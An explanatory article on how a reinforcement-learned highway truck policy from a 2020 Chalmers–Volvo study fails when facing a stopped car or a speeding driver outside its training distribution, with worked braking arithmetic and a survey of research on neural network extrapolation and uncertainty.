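# When highway traffic departs from training: learned driving policies facing speeding drivers and standstill after accidents

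## How a highway driving policy is trained

A driving policy is a rule that takes what a vehicle observes, such as the positions and speeds of the cars around it, and returns an action, such as braking or changing lane. Engineers used to write these rules by hand. Many now let a neural network learn the rule from real or simulated driving, because nobody can list every traffic situation in advance. Engineers have good reason to expect a learned policy to drive sensibly in traffic that resembles its training, but much less reason to expect this in unfamiliar traffic. The policy returns an action in both cases, and the action alone does not show whether the traffic was familiar.

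Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, gave two examples of a mismatch between training and deployment. In the obvious one, engineers train an agent (a policy in its role as decision-maker) on a one-way highway, then put it on a road with oncoming traffic. The agent would still output a decision, without any warning. In the example they call more subtle, an agent that has learned normal highway driving suddenly faces a speeding driver, or an accident that has brought traffic to a standstill.

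The second kind is harder to guard against because an operator can't keep speeding drivers and accidents off a highway the way it can keep a truck off two-way roads. The road, the lanes and the direction of travel are the same as in training, and only the speed of some other vehicle is unusual. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) returns to the same example to explain epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of experience that more data could remove. The 2020 study simulated both scenes, and a standard policy crashed in each.

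The study covers only tactical decisions, meaning when to brake, speed up or change lane. It does not cover choosing a route or holding the vehicle steady in its lane, and it did not use a real truck. Because the set-up is small and its settings are public, readers can tell exactly what the policy had and had not encountered before the two scenes, which is rarely possible for a commercial system.

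### The simulated highway

The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo Group, used SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a program that simulates traffic vehicle by vehicle. Their road has three lanes in the same direction. The ego vehicle, which the policy controls, is a truck and trailer 16 m long with a top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h). It shares the road with 25 passenger cars, each with a desired speed drawn at random between 15 and 35 m/s (54 to 126 km/h). SUMO's standard driver model controls the cars, with an adaptive cruise controller that sets speed and following distance and a second component that decides when to overtake. Cars may overtake on either side. Hoel and colleagues set the cooperation level of the lane-changing model to zero to make the traffic more demanding.

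A drive, or episode, lasts 100 one-second time steps but ends early if the truck hits something or leaves the road. Each episode starts with slower vehicles ahead of the truck and faster ones behind it, so that the policy soon has to make decisions.

The policy receives the state once a second as a list of numbers. A few give the truck's lane, its speed and whether it is changing lane. For each vehicle within 200 m, four more give how far ahead or behind it is, how far to the side it is, its speed relative to the truck and whether it is changing lane. The state includes no earlier observations. The simulation supplies these numbers directly, without a camera or radar, so if the policy responds badly to a standing car within range, the cause is not a failure to detect it.

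The policy then picks one of ten actions. Nine combine an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² with staying in lane, changing left or changing right. The tenth is hard braking, at −4 m/s². A lane change takes four seconds, or 100 m at top speed, and the truck cannot abort it.

### Rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and moves to a new state $s'$. The designers specify only what raises or lowers the reward, not which action is right. In this study, they defined the reward as follows.

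| What happens during a time step | Reward | Does the episode end? |
|---|---|---|
| The truck drives | Positive, at most 1, higher at higher speed | No |
| The truck collides or leaves the road | −10 | Yes |
| The truck forces another vehicle to brake harder than 4.5 m/s², or comes within 2.5 s of another vehicle | −10 | No |
| The truck starts a lane change | −1 | No |

The policy should not simply chase the next reward, since speeding up now may mean a crash in five seconds. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

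$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 90% of its full value, and one 69 seconds away for half. Driving earns at most 1 per second, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A crash carries a penalty of 10, but most of the loss comes from ending the episode, which forfeits future rewards worth up to 100. For episodes that ran their full 100 seconds, the researchers left the last step out of the training data so that the agent would learn as if the drive went on forever.

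The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action in the present state and driving as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over what may happen. With a complete list of Q-values, driving would be a matter of looking up the state and taking the action with the highest number. There are far too many states for such a list. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that approximates it: the state goes in, ten numbers come out, one for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest. The network in this study is small. Its first layers apply the same weights to every surrounding vehicle and then keep only the largest response to each feature, so the order in which the vehicles appear in the list makes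 no difference.

The network begins with random weights, and its first Q-values mean nothing. Training corrects each estimate by comparing it with a slightly better informed one from a second later. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\theta^-$ for an older copy. The researchers update this copy every 20,000 steps to keep the training target steadier. $M$ is a batch of 32 experiences from a memory that holds up to 500,000. Each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The target is the sum of the first two terms in the inner brackets, which are the reward the truck received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The last term is the current estimate.

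Suppose the network gives a Q-value of 80 to keeping speed behind a slower car. The truck keeps its speed and earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 82. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 82 = 82.18, so training raises the estimate slightly from 80. If the truck had hit the car, the target would have been about −9 (the reward of 1 less the penalty of 10), with no future value added, and training would have lowered the estimate. Over many such updates, the crash also lowers the estimates for the decisions several seconds earlier that led to it. This happens only if the truck experiences that kind of situation in the simulator, usually many times.

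The researchers made two standard changes to this formula. They used Double DQN, in which the current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates that action's value, and they limited the influence of very large errors.

The DQN agent started by choosing all its actions at random. The share of random actions fell to 5% over the first million steps, as the Q-values became more useful. Hoel and colleagues trained the agent for five million steps, which took 36 hours on a desktop computer. At one decision a second, that is about 58 days of nonstop driving and at most 125,000 km. Every 50,000 steps, they tested the agent on the same 100 episodes, which they had generated in the same way as the training episodes but did not use for training. The agent soon learned to brake and completed all the test episodes without a collision, although occasional collisions occurred later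 in training. With more practice, it also learned to overtake and then earned a higher return than SUMO's own driver model.

### Learned driving outside the simulator

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a network on recorded observations to reduce the difference between its output and what an expert driver did in each. There is no reward, and the policy is not trained on the results of its own mistakes, so small errors can add up once it drives by itself. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* treats closed-loop training, in which the policy is trained on the results of its own actions, as the remedy.

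Production systems rely on learned policies far more than they did in 2020. Tesla began replacing its hand-written driving rules with a single neural network for city driving earlier in 2024, and finished the replacement at the end of September that year (Fortune, 2025). In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a sympathetic account of the change, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) expect similar systems from Rivian and Mercedes-Benz in 2026, with a human driver still supervising. They describe the usual method as imitation of human drivers, followed by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. Yang and colleagues find that imitation is still the main training method. Some researchers are trying to train without human demonstrations. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) reports a planner that learns from a teacher policy trained by reinforcement learning, without copying human trajectories.

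Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses a learned model to generate the vehicle's path and trains it by reinforcement learning in simulation. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each path. Waymo calls that layer non-negotiable in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and acknowledges that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. These systems are much larger than the truck's network and have far more varied experience, so the small study may not predict how often they fail, but they also depend on what their training contained.

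### What counts as nominal

In the 2020 study, nominal conditions are the traffic that the simulator produces under the settings above: one direction, three lanes, 25 cars, desired speeds from 15 to 35 m/s, and a particular model of how drivers follow and overtake. The researchers chose these settings; they are not a finding about what highways are normally like. Drivers may legally exceed the upper limit of 35 m/s (126 km/h) on unrestricted stretches of the German autobahn. The lower limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h) excludes cars whose drivers choose to crawl or stand still. If the researchers had set it to 0, slow and standing cars would have been nominal too.

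The training distribution is the set of situations the policy met in training and how often it met each one. The settings determine only part of it. A car's desired speed is the speed it would drive on an open road, but it drives slower when stuck behind the truck, so the policy may well have met slow cars behind it but never a stationary car ahead. The distribution also depends on the policy's own driving, because an agent gets into dangerous situations less often once it stops acting at random and learns to keep its distance. Since the researchers placed slow cars in front and fast cars behind, overtaking is needed more often than on an actual highway.

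Distribution shift occurs when the probability of a situation $s$ in use, $p_{\text{use}}(s)$, differs from its probability in training, $p_{\text{train}}(s)$. A single situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ is zero or close to zero.

Distribution shift and out-of-distribution (OOD) situations can each occur almost without the other. If most cars on a road have a desired speed of 30 to 35 m/s, the traffic as a whole has shifted, even though every car is within the training range and training included many similar scenes. Now suppose a road matches the simulator except that once a year a car breaks down in the right-hand lane. The distribution over the year barely changes, and statistics on average speed and density would probably not show the event, but the situation is OOD for the truck that comes up behind the car.

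Whether a situation is OOD depends on how the policy was trained. The same standing car would be in-distribution for a policy trained in a simulator that included queues. The boundary is also not sharp. A car with a desired speed of 36 m/s is strictly outside the training range, but few people would expect it to cause trouble. Only testing can show how far outside the range a situation must be before the policy drives worse.

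The network's input does not include the direction a vehicle is facing. When the truck drives at 25 m/s, a car ahead driving at the lowest desired speed has a relative speed of −10 m/s, a standing car has one of −25 m/s, and an oncoming car at 25 m/s has one of −50 m/s. A person would call the oncoming car a different kind of situation, but in the policy's input it is a larger negative value of the same variable.

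## What a speeding driver or standing traffic changes

A stationary car ahead is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the truck's policy, meaning that the situation has near-zero probability in the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses the same criterion to define a corner case, the industry's usual term for an unusual and difficult scene, regardless of whether a person would find the scene strange. The paper is about recognizing objects in sensor data, but its definition also works for a driving policy if the traffic situation replaces the image.

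Schmidt and colleagues object to older definitions that list scenes people find difficult. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly. Yet when they wrote, the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive by themselves under set conditions, operated only in jams. For a policy trained only in jams, free-flowing traffic would be the departure from training.

Hoel and colleagues staged two scenes with unfamiliar speeds. In one, a car is stopped by an accident (0 m/s), and in the other, a driver is speeding at 55 m/s.

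### Problems that look similar

An event that is rare in training poses a different problem from one that never occurs there. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in a million time steps, the truck would meet it about five times in its five million steps of training, which may be too few to learn from. Longer training in the same simulator would provide more of these cut-ins, but it would never include a car that stays stopped in the truck's lane.

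A crash alone therefore doesn't prove that a situation was OOD. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when training and use have identical distributions, because every training set is finite. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of OOD.

A sensor fault changes what the policy receives while the traffic stays the same. If a radar reports a car driving at 20 m/s as stationary, the policy gets the same numbers as in the standstill scene, but braking hard is now a mistake. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a shift by the mechanism that changed: the starting situation, the sensing, the software or hardware that runs the policy, the way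 one state leads to the next, or the reward.

Such a change may not be visible in the data alone. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent at first begins 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera image is correct. After the change, it begins only 30% of them there, but the image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" at the start of 70% of runs in both cases, so statistics on the starting images would not show the change. Unlike this example, neither of the 2020 scenes involves a sensor fault.

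Unlike a speeding driver, who is just in a hurry, an attacker looks for inputs or manoeuvres that make a particular policy fail, and these may lie well inside the training ranges. Traffic counts can give a rough idea of how often a truck will meet speeding drivers, but not of what an attacker will choose.

A new road type changes many things at once, not just one vehicle's speed. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which a policy trained on urban streets drove in unfamiliar types of scenes at up to 90 km/h. The braking distances, steering response and input speed values were all new to the policy, and its view reached only 96 m ahead.

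### Which situations occur, and how drivers respond

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For a driving policy, the input is the state $s$, and the outcome is the state $s'$ that follows action $a$:

$$p_{\text{train}}(s) \neq p_{\text{use}}(s), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s,a) = p_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

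A highway with more fast cars than the simulator, whose drivers otherwise behave in the same way, is an example. If the drivers behave differently, the equality on the right fails. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, make the drivers' part explicit. In their model, the next state depends on the vehicle's own action and on the actions $h$ of the surrounding drivers, which depend on the state. Averaging over what the drivers may do gives

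$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_h P(s' \mid s,a,h)\; p(h \mid s)$$

The laws of motion fix $P$, but $p(h \mid s)$ depends on who is driving. If drivers stop making room for a merging truck, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ changes, even from the same starting positions and speeds. This is a change in transition dynamics, also called concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signals, where traffic may develop very differently over the next few minutes even with the same number of cars in each lane.

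The speeding scene, as simulated, is mainly a covariate shift. The driver brakes when the truck pulls out, as a driver in training would, but starts from a speed that training did not include. The standstill scene also involves a covariate shift, but the car in the accident behaves differently too, because it stays stopped. In training, a car with a free road ahead sped up towards its desired speed of at least 15 m/s, so a car at 0 m/s would soon have pulled away.

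Whether this counts as a change in response depends on what the state includes. If it includes each driver's desired speed, the stopped car is a car with a desired speed of zero, and only the situation is new. But the truck's network doesn't receive desired speeds, and Hoel and colleagues note that the truck can't observe the internal state of the driver models. If the state includes only the network's inputs, the response has changed, because the same inputs now lead to a different future than in training. On a real highway, both scenes would probably involve more changes in response, since a driver at 198 km/h may brake late and drivers near an accident may swerve.

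The way other vehicles respond can affect a policy's driving even when the starting scenes stay the same. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies in 1,000 interaction-heavy scenes, mostly urban, and varied the model that controlled the other vehicles. One policy had learned by self-play, in which it controls all the vehicles during training. It scored 59.5 out of 100 in traffic controlled by the same kind of policy, but 46.7 when a rule-based car-following model controlled the traffic. The researchers conclude that such policies overfit to their training opponents. These two scores alone are weak evidence for that, because the car-following traffic may simply be harder to drive in. A rule-based planner, which had no training opponents, also scored lower in that traffic, falling from 29.1 to 24.0.

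*CaRL* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for planners that were trained by imitation on recorded traffic, which does not react to them, and then had to drive among cars that did react. But new behaviour does not always make driving worse. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-based traffic agents with learned ones, a learned planner's score rose from 83.2 to 88.5, while a rule-based planner's fell from 72.4 to 70.8. Jiang and colleagues, who studied highway driving and the handover of objects between people and robots, found that training with a different distribution of human behaviour from the one used in the test can give better results than training with the same one. A shift in behaviour is therefore a reason to test a policy again, since its performance may improve or worsen.

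Work on imitation learning also uses "covariate shift" for a change that the policy itself causes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces this shift to feedback between a policy's decisions and its later inputs. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, tests for a related problem by adding noise to the vehicle's controls to push the vehicle into unfamiliar states. In the standstill scene, feedback occurs without added noise, because every second without braking brings the truck closer to the stopped car at full speed, and so further from the situations in the policy's training data.

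### The stopped car in numbers

The truck starts in the right-hand lane at 25 m/s, 300 m behind the stopped car. Several slower cars in the centre lane prevent it from changing lanes. The scene Hoel and colleagues tested has one stationary car with moving cars beside it and no queue, although their introduction refers to standstill traffic.

They do not give stopping distances, but these follow from their settings if the stated distances are free road. A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of

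$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The stopped car comes within the 200 m sensor range after 4 seconds. At 25 m/s, the truck needs 25²/2 = 312.5 m to stop with gentle braking of 1 m/s². Even if it starts braking gently as soon as the car is in range, it hits the car at $\sqrt{25^2 - 2 \times 200}$ = 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. With hard braking of 4 m/s², it needs only 78 m to stop.

So the truck has time to stop, even if it holds its speed for almost 5 seconds after the car comes into range and then brakes hard. Because the policy decides once a second, the last time it can start braking hard and avoid a collision is 8 seconds into the scene, with 100 m left. A second later only 75 m remain, and the truck would hit the car at 5 m/s even with hard braking. If it started braking gently as soon as the car came into range, it could wait 7 seconds before switching to hard braking and still stop.

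The truck rarely had to act this early in training. The slowest car in nominal traffic drives at 15 m/s, so the truck has to slow by only 10 m/s to match it. If it brakes gently, the gap shrinks by 10²/2 = 50 m. To also keep the 2.5-second gap required by the reward, it has to start braking about 91 m behind the car. A policy could therefore ignore a slower car for more than half of the sensor range without a crash or a penalty.

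That habit would be dangerous behind a stopped car. The closing speed is 2.5 times as high as behind the slowest training car, so braking takes 6.25 times the distance, which grows with the square of the speed. Gentle braking from 91 m would end in a collision at 21 m/s. Hard braking from 91 m would avoid a collision, but from 50 m it would end in one at 15 m/s. The policy that Hoel and colleagues tested did brake too late, but it may not have followed a fixed distance rule.

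### The speeding car in numbers

In the other scene, a slow vehicle ahead gives the truck a reason to overtake on the left, where a car is approaching from behind at 55 m/s. The paper does not state the distances below, but they follow from the speeds and lane-change duration it gives. With the truck at 25 m/s, the car gains 30 m every second, or 120 m during the four-second lane change. The fastest car in the training traffic, at 35 m/s, would gain 40 m in that time.

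A car in the left lane might be 80 m behind the truck when the truck starts to move into that lane. At 35 m/s, the car would still be 40 m behind when the truck finished changing lanes, even without braking. At 55 m/s, it would draw level in 2.7 seconds, while the truck was still moving across and could no longer abort the lane change.

Suppose the speeding car brakes at 4.5 m/s², the hardest braking the truck can force on another vehicle without a penalty. Slowing from 55 to 25 m/s then uses up 30²/(2 × 4.5) = 100 m of the gap, compared with 11 m when slowing from 35 m/s. If the driver reacts only after the truck has completed its lane change, the speeding car needs a gap of 120 + 100 = 220 m, compared with 51 m for the fastest training car. Because 220 m exceeds the sensor range, the speeding car could be too far back for the truck to detect and still too close for a safe lane change. Waiting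 would delay the truck only briefly, since a car 200 m behind at 55 m/s passes in less than 7 seconds.

### What the network receives

The network does not receive speeds in metres per second. It receives each car's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20 m/s, the width of the training speed range. It also receives the truck's own speed on a scale from −1 at standstill to 1 at 25 m/s. The scaling rules come from Hoel and colleagues, and applying them to the two scenes and a few comparisons gives these values:

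| Situation | Truck's speed (m/s) | Car's speed (m/s) | Scaled truck speed | Scaled relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest training car | 25 | 15 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fastest training car | 25 | 35 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stopped car | 25 | 0 | 1 | −1.25 |
| Speeding car | 25 | 55 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fastest training car, slow truck | 5 | 35 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Stopped car, truck already braking | 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

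While the truck drives at 25 m/s, both scenes look easy to recognise. Relative speeds in nominal traffic range from −0.5 to 0.5, except when a car brakes for another, and the values in these two scenes, −1.25 and 1.5, are far outside that range.

But a scaled relative speed of 1.5 can also occur in training, when the truck has slowed to 5 m/s and a car passes at 35 m/s. The truck's random actions early in training included hard braking, so this may well have happened, though Hoel and colleagues don't report how often. They say all the scaled inputs lie between −1 and 1, but in their nominal traffic, relative speed is sure to stay in that range only while the truck drives at 15 m/s or more.

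The speeding car may be unfamiliar because of a combination of input values. A truck speed of 1 is common in training and a relative speed of 1.5 is possible, but together they describe a car travelling at 55 m/s, which training did not include. Checking each input separately would miss this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) distinguishes a shift in a single variable from a shift in the joint distribution, which can occur without a shift in any single variable.

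The network's first layers process the four numbers for each surrounding car without the truck's speed, which enters only in later layers. Suppose one car travels at 55 m/s behind a truck at 25 m/s, and another travels at 35 m/s behind a truck at 5 m/s. Both cars are 30 m/s faster than the truck, so if their position and lane-change state also match, the first layers produce the same output for both, and only the later layers can distinguish the two cases.

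This overlap could also help the policy. The car gains 120 m during a lane change in both cases, so a policy that had learned not to pull out in front of fast cars at 5 m/s could do the same at 25 m/s. The input ranges don't show whether it would, because that depends on how many such cases it encountered in training and what it learned from them.

At first, the stopped car can be recognised as novel from a single value, its relative speed. A value of −1.25 means that the car is 25 m/s slower than the truck. Since that is the truck's top speed, a car facing the same way must be standing still. As the truck brakes, though, the value moves back towards the range seen in training. At a truck speed of 10 m/s it reaches −0.5, the same as for the slowest training car seen from a truck at full speed. A check on relative speed alone would no longer flag the car, although it is still stationary and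 the truck still needs 12.5 m of hard braking or 50 m of gentle braking to stop.

### Borderline cases

A car at 37 m/s is barely outside the training range of desired speeds. When the truck drives at 25 m/s, the car's scaled relative speed is 0.6, the same as for a 35 m/s car when the truck drives at 23 m/s. With the truck at 25 m/s, the faster car gains 48 m during a lane change and a 35 m/s car gains 40 m, so a policy that leaves a reasonable margin should handle it.

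A queue's speed of 12 m/s is also only slightly outside the training range, with a scaled value of −0.65. Gentle braking uses up 84.5 m of the gap, well within the sensor range. The number and arrangement of the cars may be less familiar than their speed. Schmidt and colleagues compare their definition with an older classification that includes such cases as collective anomalies, in which known objects appear in an unseen quantity. Training could have included something similar, however, since three cars side by side at 15 m/s would also have blocked the road and held up the traffic behind them.

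A stopped car in the next lane has the same speed relative to the truck as one straight ahead, and neither appears in training. But when the stopped car is in the next lane, the truck can safely drive as normal if it stays in its own lane. The older classification likewise separates novel scenarios, which carry no increased risk of collision, from anomalous ones, which carry a high risk. This novel scenario can become anomalous within seconds if a driver behind the stopped car pulls out in front of the truck.

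With a full standstill across all three lanes, the truck needs the same 78 or 312.5 m to stop as it does behind one stopped car. The slow cars in the 2020 scene already ruled out a lane change, so the first few seconds pose much the same problem. Later, the centre lane in the tested scene keeps moving and may offer a way past, while in a full standstill the truck has to wait and the cars behind it have to stop as well. Wibowo and colleagues warn against extending a claim of robustness to untested changes, so stopping safely behind one car does not show that a policy can handle a queue.

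## Why the policy gives no warning

When the stopped car comes into range, the truck's input contains a relative speed far from the usual values, but nothing in the output indicates this. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) only adds, multiplies and compares numbers, so it can process any input of the right form, whether or not training included anything similar.

The truck always has an action to take, because one of the ten Q-values is always the highest. But the network's estimates for unfamiliar situations may be too high or too low, and an action whose value is overestimated is more likely to be chosen. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning that a value estimate is wrong because the data contain few or no examples of that action in that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error persists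 in policies that learn only from recorded data, because they can't try the action and correct the estimate. The truck's policy could try its preferred actions during training, but only in the simulator's traffic, where no car ahead stayed stopped.

The ten Q-values don't indicate how much experience they are based on. A Q-value of 80 for keeping speed may be based on thousands of similar moments or on none. The network calculates each Q-value by adding an estimate of the situation's overall value to an estimate of the action's advantage. If the estimate of the situation's value is too high, all ten Q-values rise by the same amount and the choice of action stays the same.

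Testing could expose the problem if the test cases included the situations missing from training. The truck's 100 test episodes used the same settings as training, so none could contain a car with a desired speed of 0 or 55 m/s, and more such episodes would not have helped. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, notes a similar gap in existing benchmark suites, which lack low-speed traffic.

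The choice of test cases can greatly change an agent's measured failure rate. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) started each trained agent from the middle of another agent's successful run, with the same simulated walking robot and the same physics. With a human-shaped robot, agents trained with PPO, a common method, failed in 3.9% of regular tests but from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to knock over, PPO agents failed from only 3.5% of the states that other PPO agents had reached.

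An unfamiliar situation doesn't always make a policy fail. The argument is that if it does, neither the policy's output nor the usual tests will show it beforehand. The failure then first appears as a collision, or as a smaller safety margin that nobody measures.

### The two crashes

The DQN agent learned to complete all 100 test episodes without a collision, but these add up to less than three hours of driving. A policy that crashed in 3% of such episodes would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test.

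In the standstill scene, the DQN agent braked as it approached the stopped car, but not early enough. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes a similar test in which the agent braked too late to avoid the collision. In the speeding scene, the agent changed to the left lane, and the speeding car could not brake fast enough. Both decisions would have been reasonable in the traffic the agent had trained in.

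The 2020 paper describes one instance of each scene, which Hoel and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem. The crashes show that a policy with a clean test record can fail in this way, but they do not give a failure rate, because the study did not vary the gaps and speeds. The study's other agent, an ensemble of ten networks, also gave its highest Q-values to keeping speed in one scene and changing lane in the other, which makes it less likely that the problem was a quirk of a single network.

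### How a network continues a trend

Every layer of the truck's network except the last uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of this kind is a patchwork of linear pieces. Within one piece, the Q-values for an input $\xi$ are

$$Q(\xi) = V\xi + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are constant. Training adjusts the pieces to fit the data. Beyond the data, nothing corrects them.

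Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on simple functions and found that their predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs left the training range ($R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is an exact straight line). The networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered enough directions, but they failed on quadratic ones. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, likewise found that a standard network typically continues the trend it learned near the edge of its training data.

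This matters for the stopped car because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed. Suppose a network has learned the distance needed for hard braking from examples where the car ahead was at most 10 m/s slower than the truck. At 10 m/s the distance is 12.5 m and grows by 2.5 m for each additional metre per second. Extending that rate in a straight line gives 50 m at 25 m/s, but the truck needs 78 m. A policy that relied on this estimate would brake harder and sooner for a stopped car than for a slow one, but would still hit it.

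The truck's network learned Q-values, not braking distances, so the example shows only how such an error could arise. The proof by Xu and colleagues covers extremely wide two-layer networks under idealised training, although they found the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes. Hoel and colleagues report the DQN agent's actions in the two scenes but not its Q-values. The actions are consistent with a trend continued beyond the training data, but nobody has confirmed that this caused them.

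The speeding car poses another problem because no training example combined its closing speed with a truck at full speed. Xu and colleagues' condition for correct extrapolation fails when the data lack such combinations of features, for example when an image collection shows camels only in deserts.

One might expect a network to become less decisive as its input gets stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, can do the opposite. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the difference between the outputs for categories $i$ and $j$ is

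$$f_i(\alpha\xi) - f_j(\alpha\xi) = \alpha\,(V_i - V_j)\,\xi + (a_i - a_j)$$

The difference grows with $\alpha$, so the classifier's confidence in one category approaches 100% for almost any starting input. Hein and colleagues conclude that a method using only the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as unfamiliar.

The theorem does not directly cover the truck, because Q-values are not confidences and highway speeds can't grow without limit. But the same algebra applies to the gap between two Q-values, so a clear preference for one action is not evidence that the policy has experience with the situation.

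Other designs behave differently far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that networks based on distance to stored examples give every category nearly equal probability there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that dominates in that region. Ziomek and colleagues found that a single normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers inside the network, keeps the output within bounds. But a bounded output can still be wrong. If the estimated braking distance levelled off just above 12.5 m, it would be even further from the correct 78 m than the straight-line estimate is.

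Policies that work from camera images may not continue trends in this way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards one constant answer, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. In one experiment, the network scored 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Declining was the best choice without looking at the image, so the network declined more often on unfamiliar images.

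Whether this would help a driving policy depends on its default action. Most moments in recorded highway driving call for neither hard braking nor a swerve, so the best guess without seeing the road is probably to carry on. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network, and they do not claim to know when the pattern will hold.

### The truck did brake

In the standstill scene, the DQN agent braked even though it had never approached a car that stayed stopped, so something it had learned about slower cars carried over. Hard braking from 75 m is too late to prevent a crash, but it removes 96% of the impact energy.

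This partial success also makes the failure harder to notice. A truck that accelerated towards a stopped car would alarm an observer, but one that keeps its speed at 150 m and brakes later looks normal until it is too close to stop in time. A developer who checked only whether the policy brakes for stopped cars would have passed it. Hoel takes the cautious view that an agent can solve only the types of situation it encountered in training, which makes the choice of training scenes crucial.

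### A falling Q-value as an alarm

A correct Q-value would drop sharply as a collision became likely, because a crash ends all future rewards. An engineer could use that drop to trigger an alarm without changing the network.

Several experiments give this idea some support. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a learned value declined as simulated agents approached a safety violation. The value was noisy from moment to moment, although its rolling average was steadier. In three test layouts, its correlation with distance to the nearest hazard was only 0.20 to 0.44. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated a safety margin that should be low when an agent needs human oversight. Over 100 episodes of the Atari game Beamrider, the margin tended to shrink as the agent neared destruction. However, the agent had trained on this game, so the result is weak evidence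 about unfamiliar situations.

Lan and colleagues directly tested Q-values on unfamiliar states, using agents trained with a method called SAC. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Q-values for states that other SAC agents had reached.

| Robot | States from which the agent failed | States from which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 ± 136 | 305 ± 182 |
| Two-legged walker | 298 ± 135 | 394 ± 112 |
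| One-legged hopper | 337 ± 47 | 355 ± 29 |

On average, Q-values were lower before failures, but the ranges overlapped and were almost the same for the hopper. The humanoid agents' Q-values averaged 590 on their own usual states but were much lower even on unfamiliar states they handled well. An alarm set to catch most failures would also have gone off in many of those harmless cases.

Another difficulty is that the truck's reward depends on speed as well as safety, so the correct Q-value falls when the truck gets stuck behind a slow car, even if there is no danger. A Q-value is also an average, so 80 could mean steady driving in slow traffic, or an 18% chance of an immediate crash and otherwise a clear road with a value of 100.

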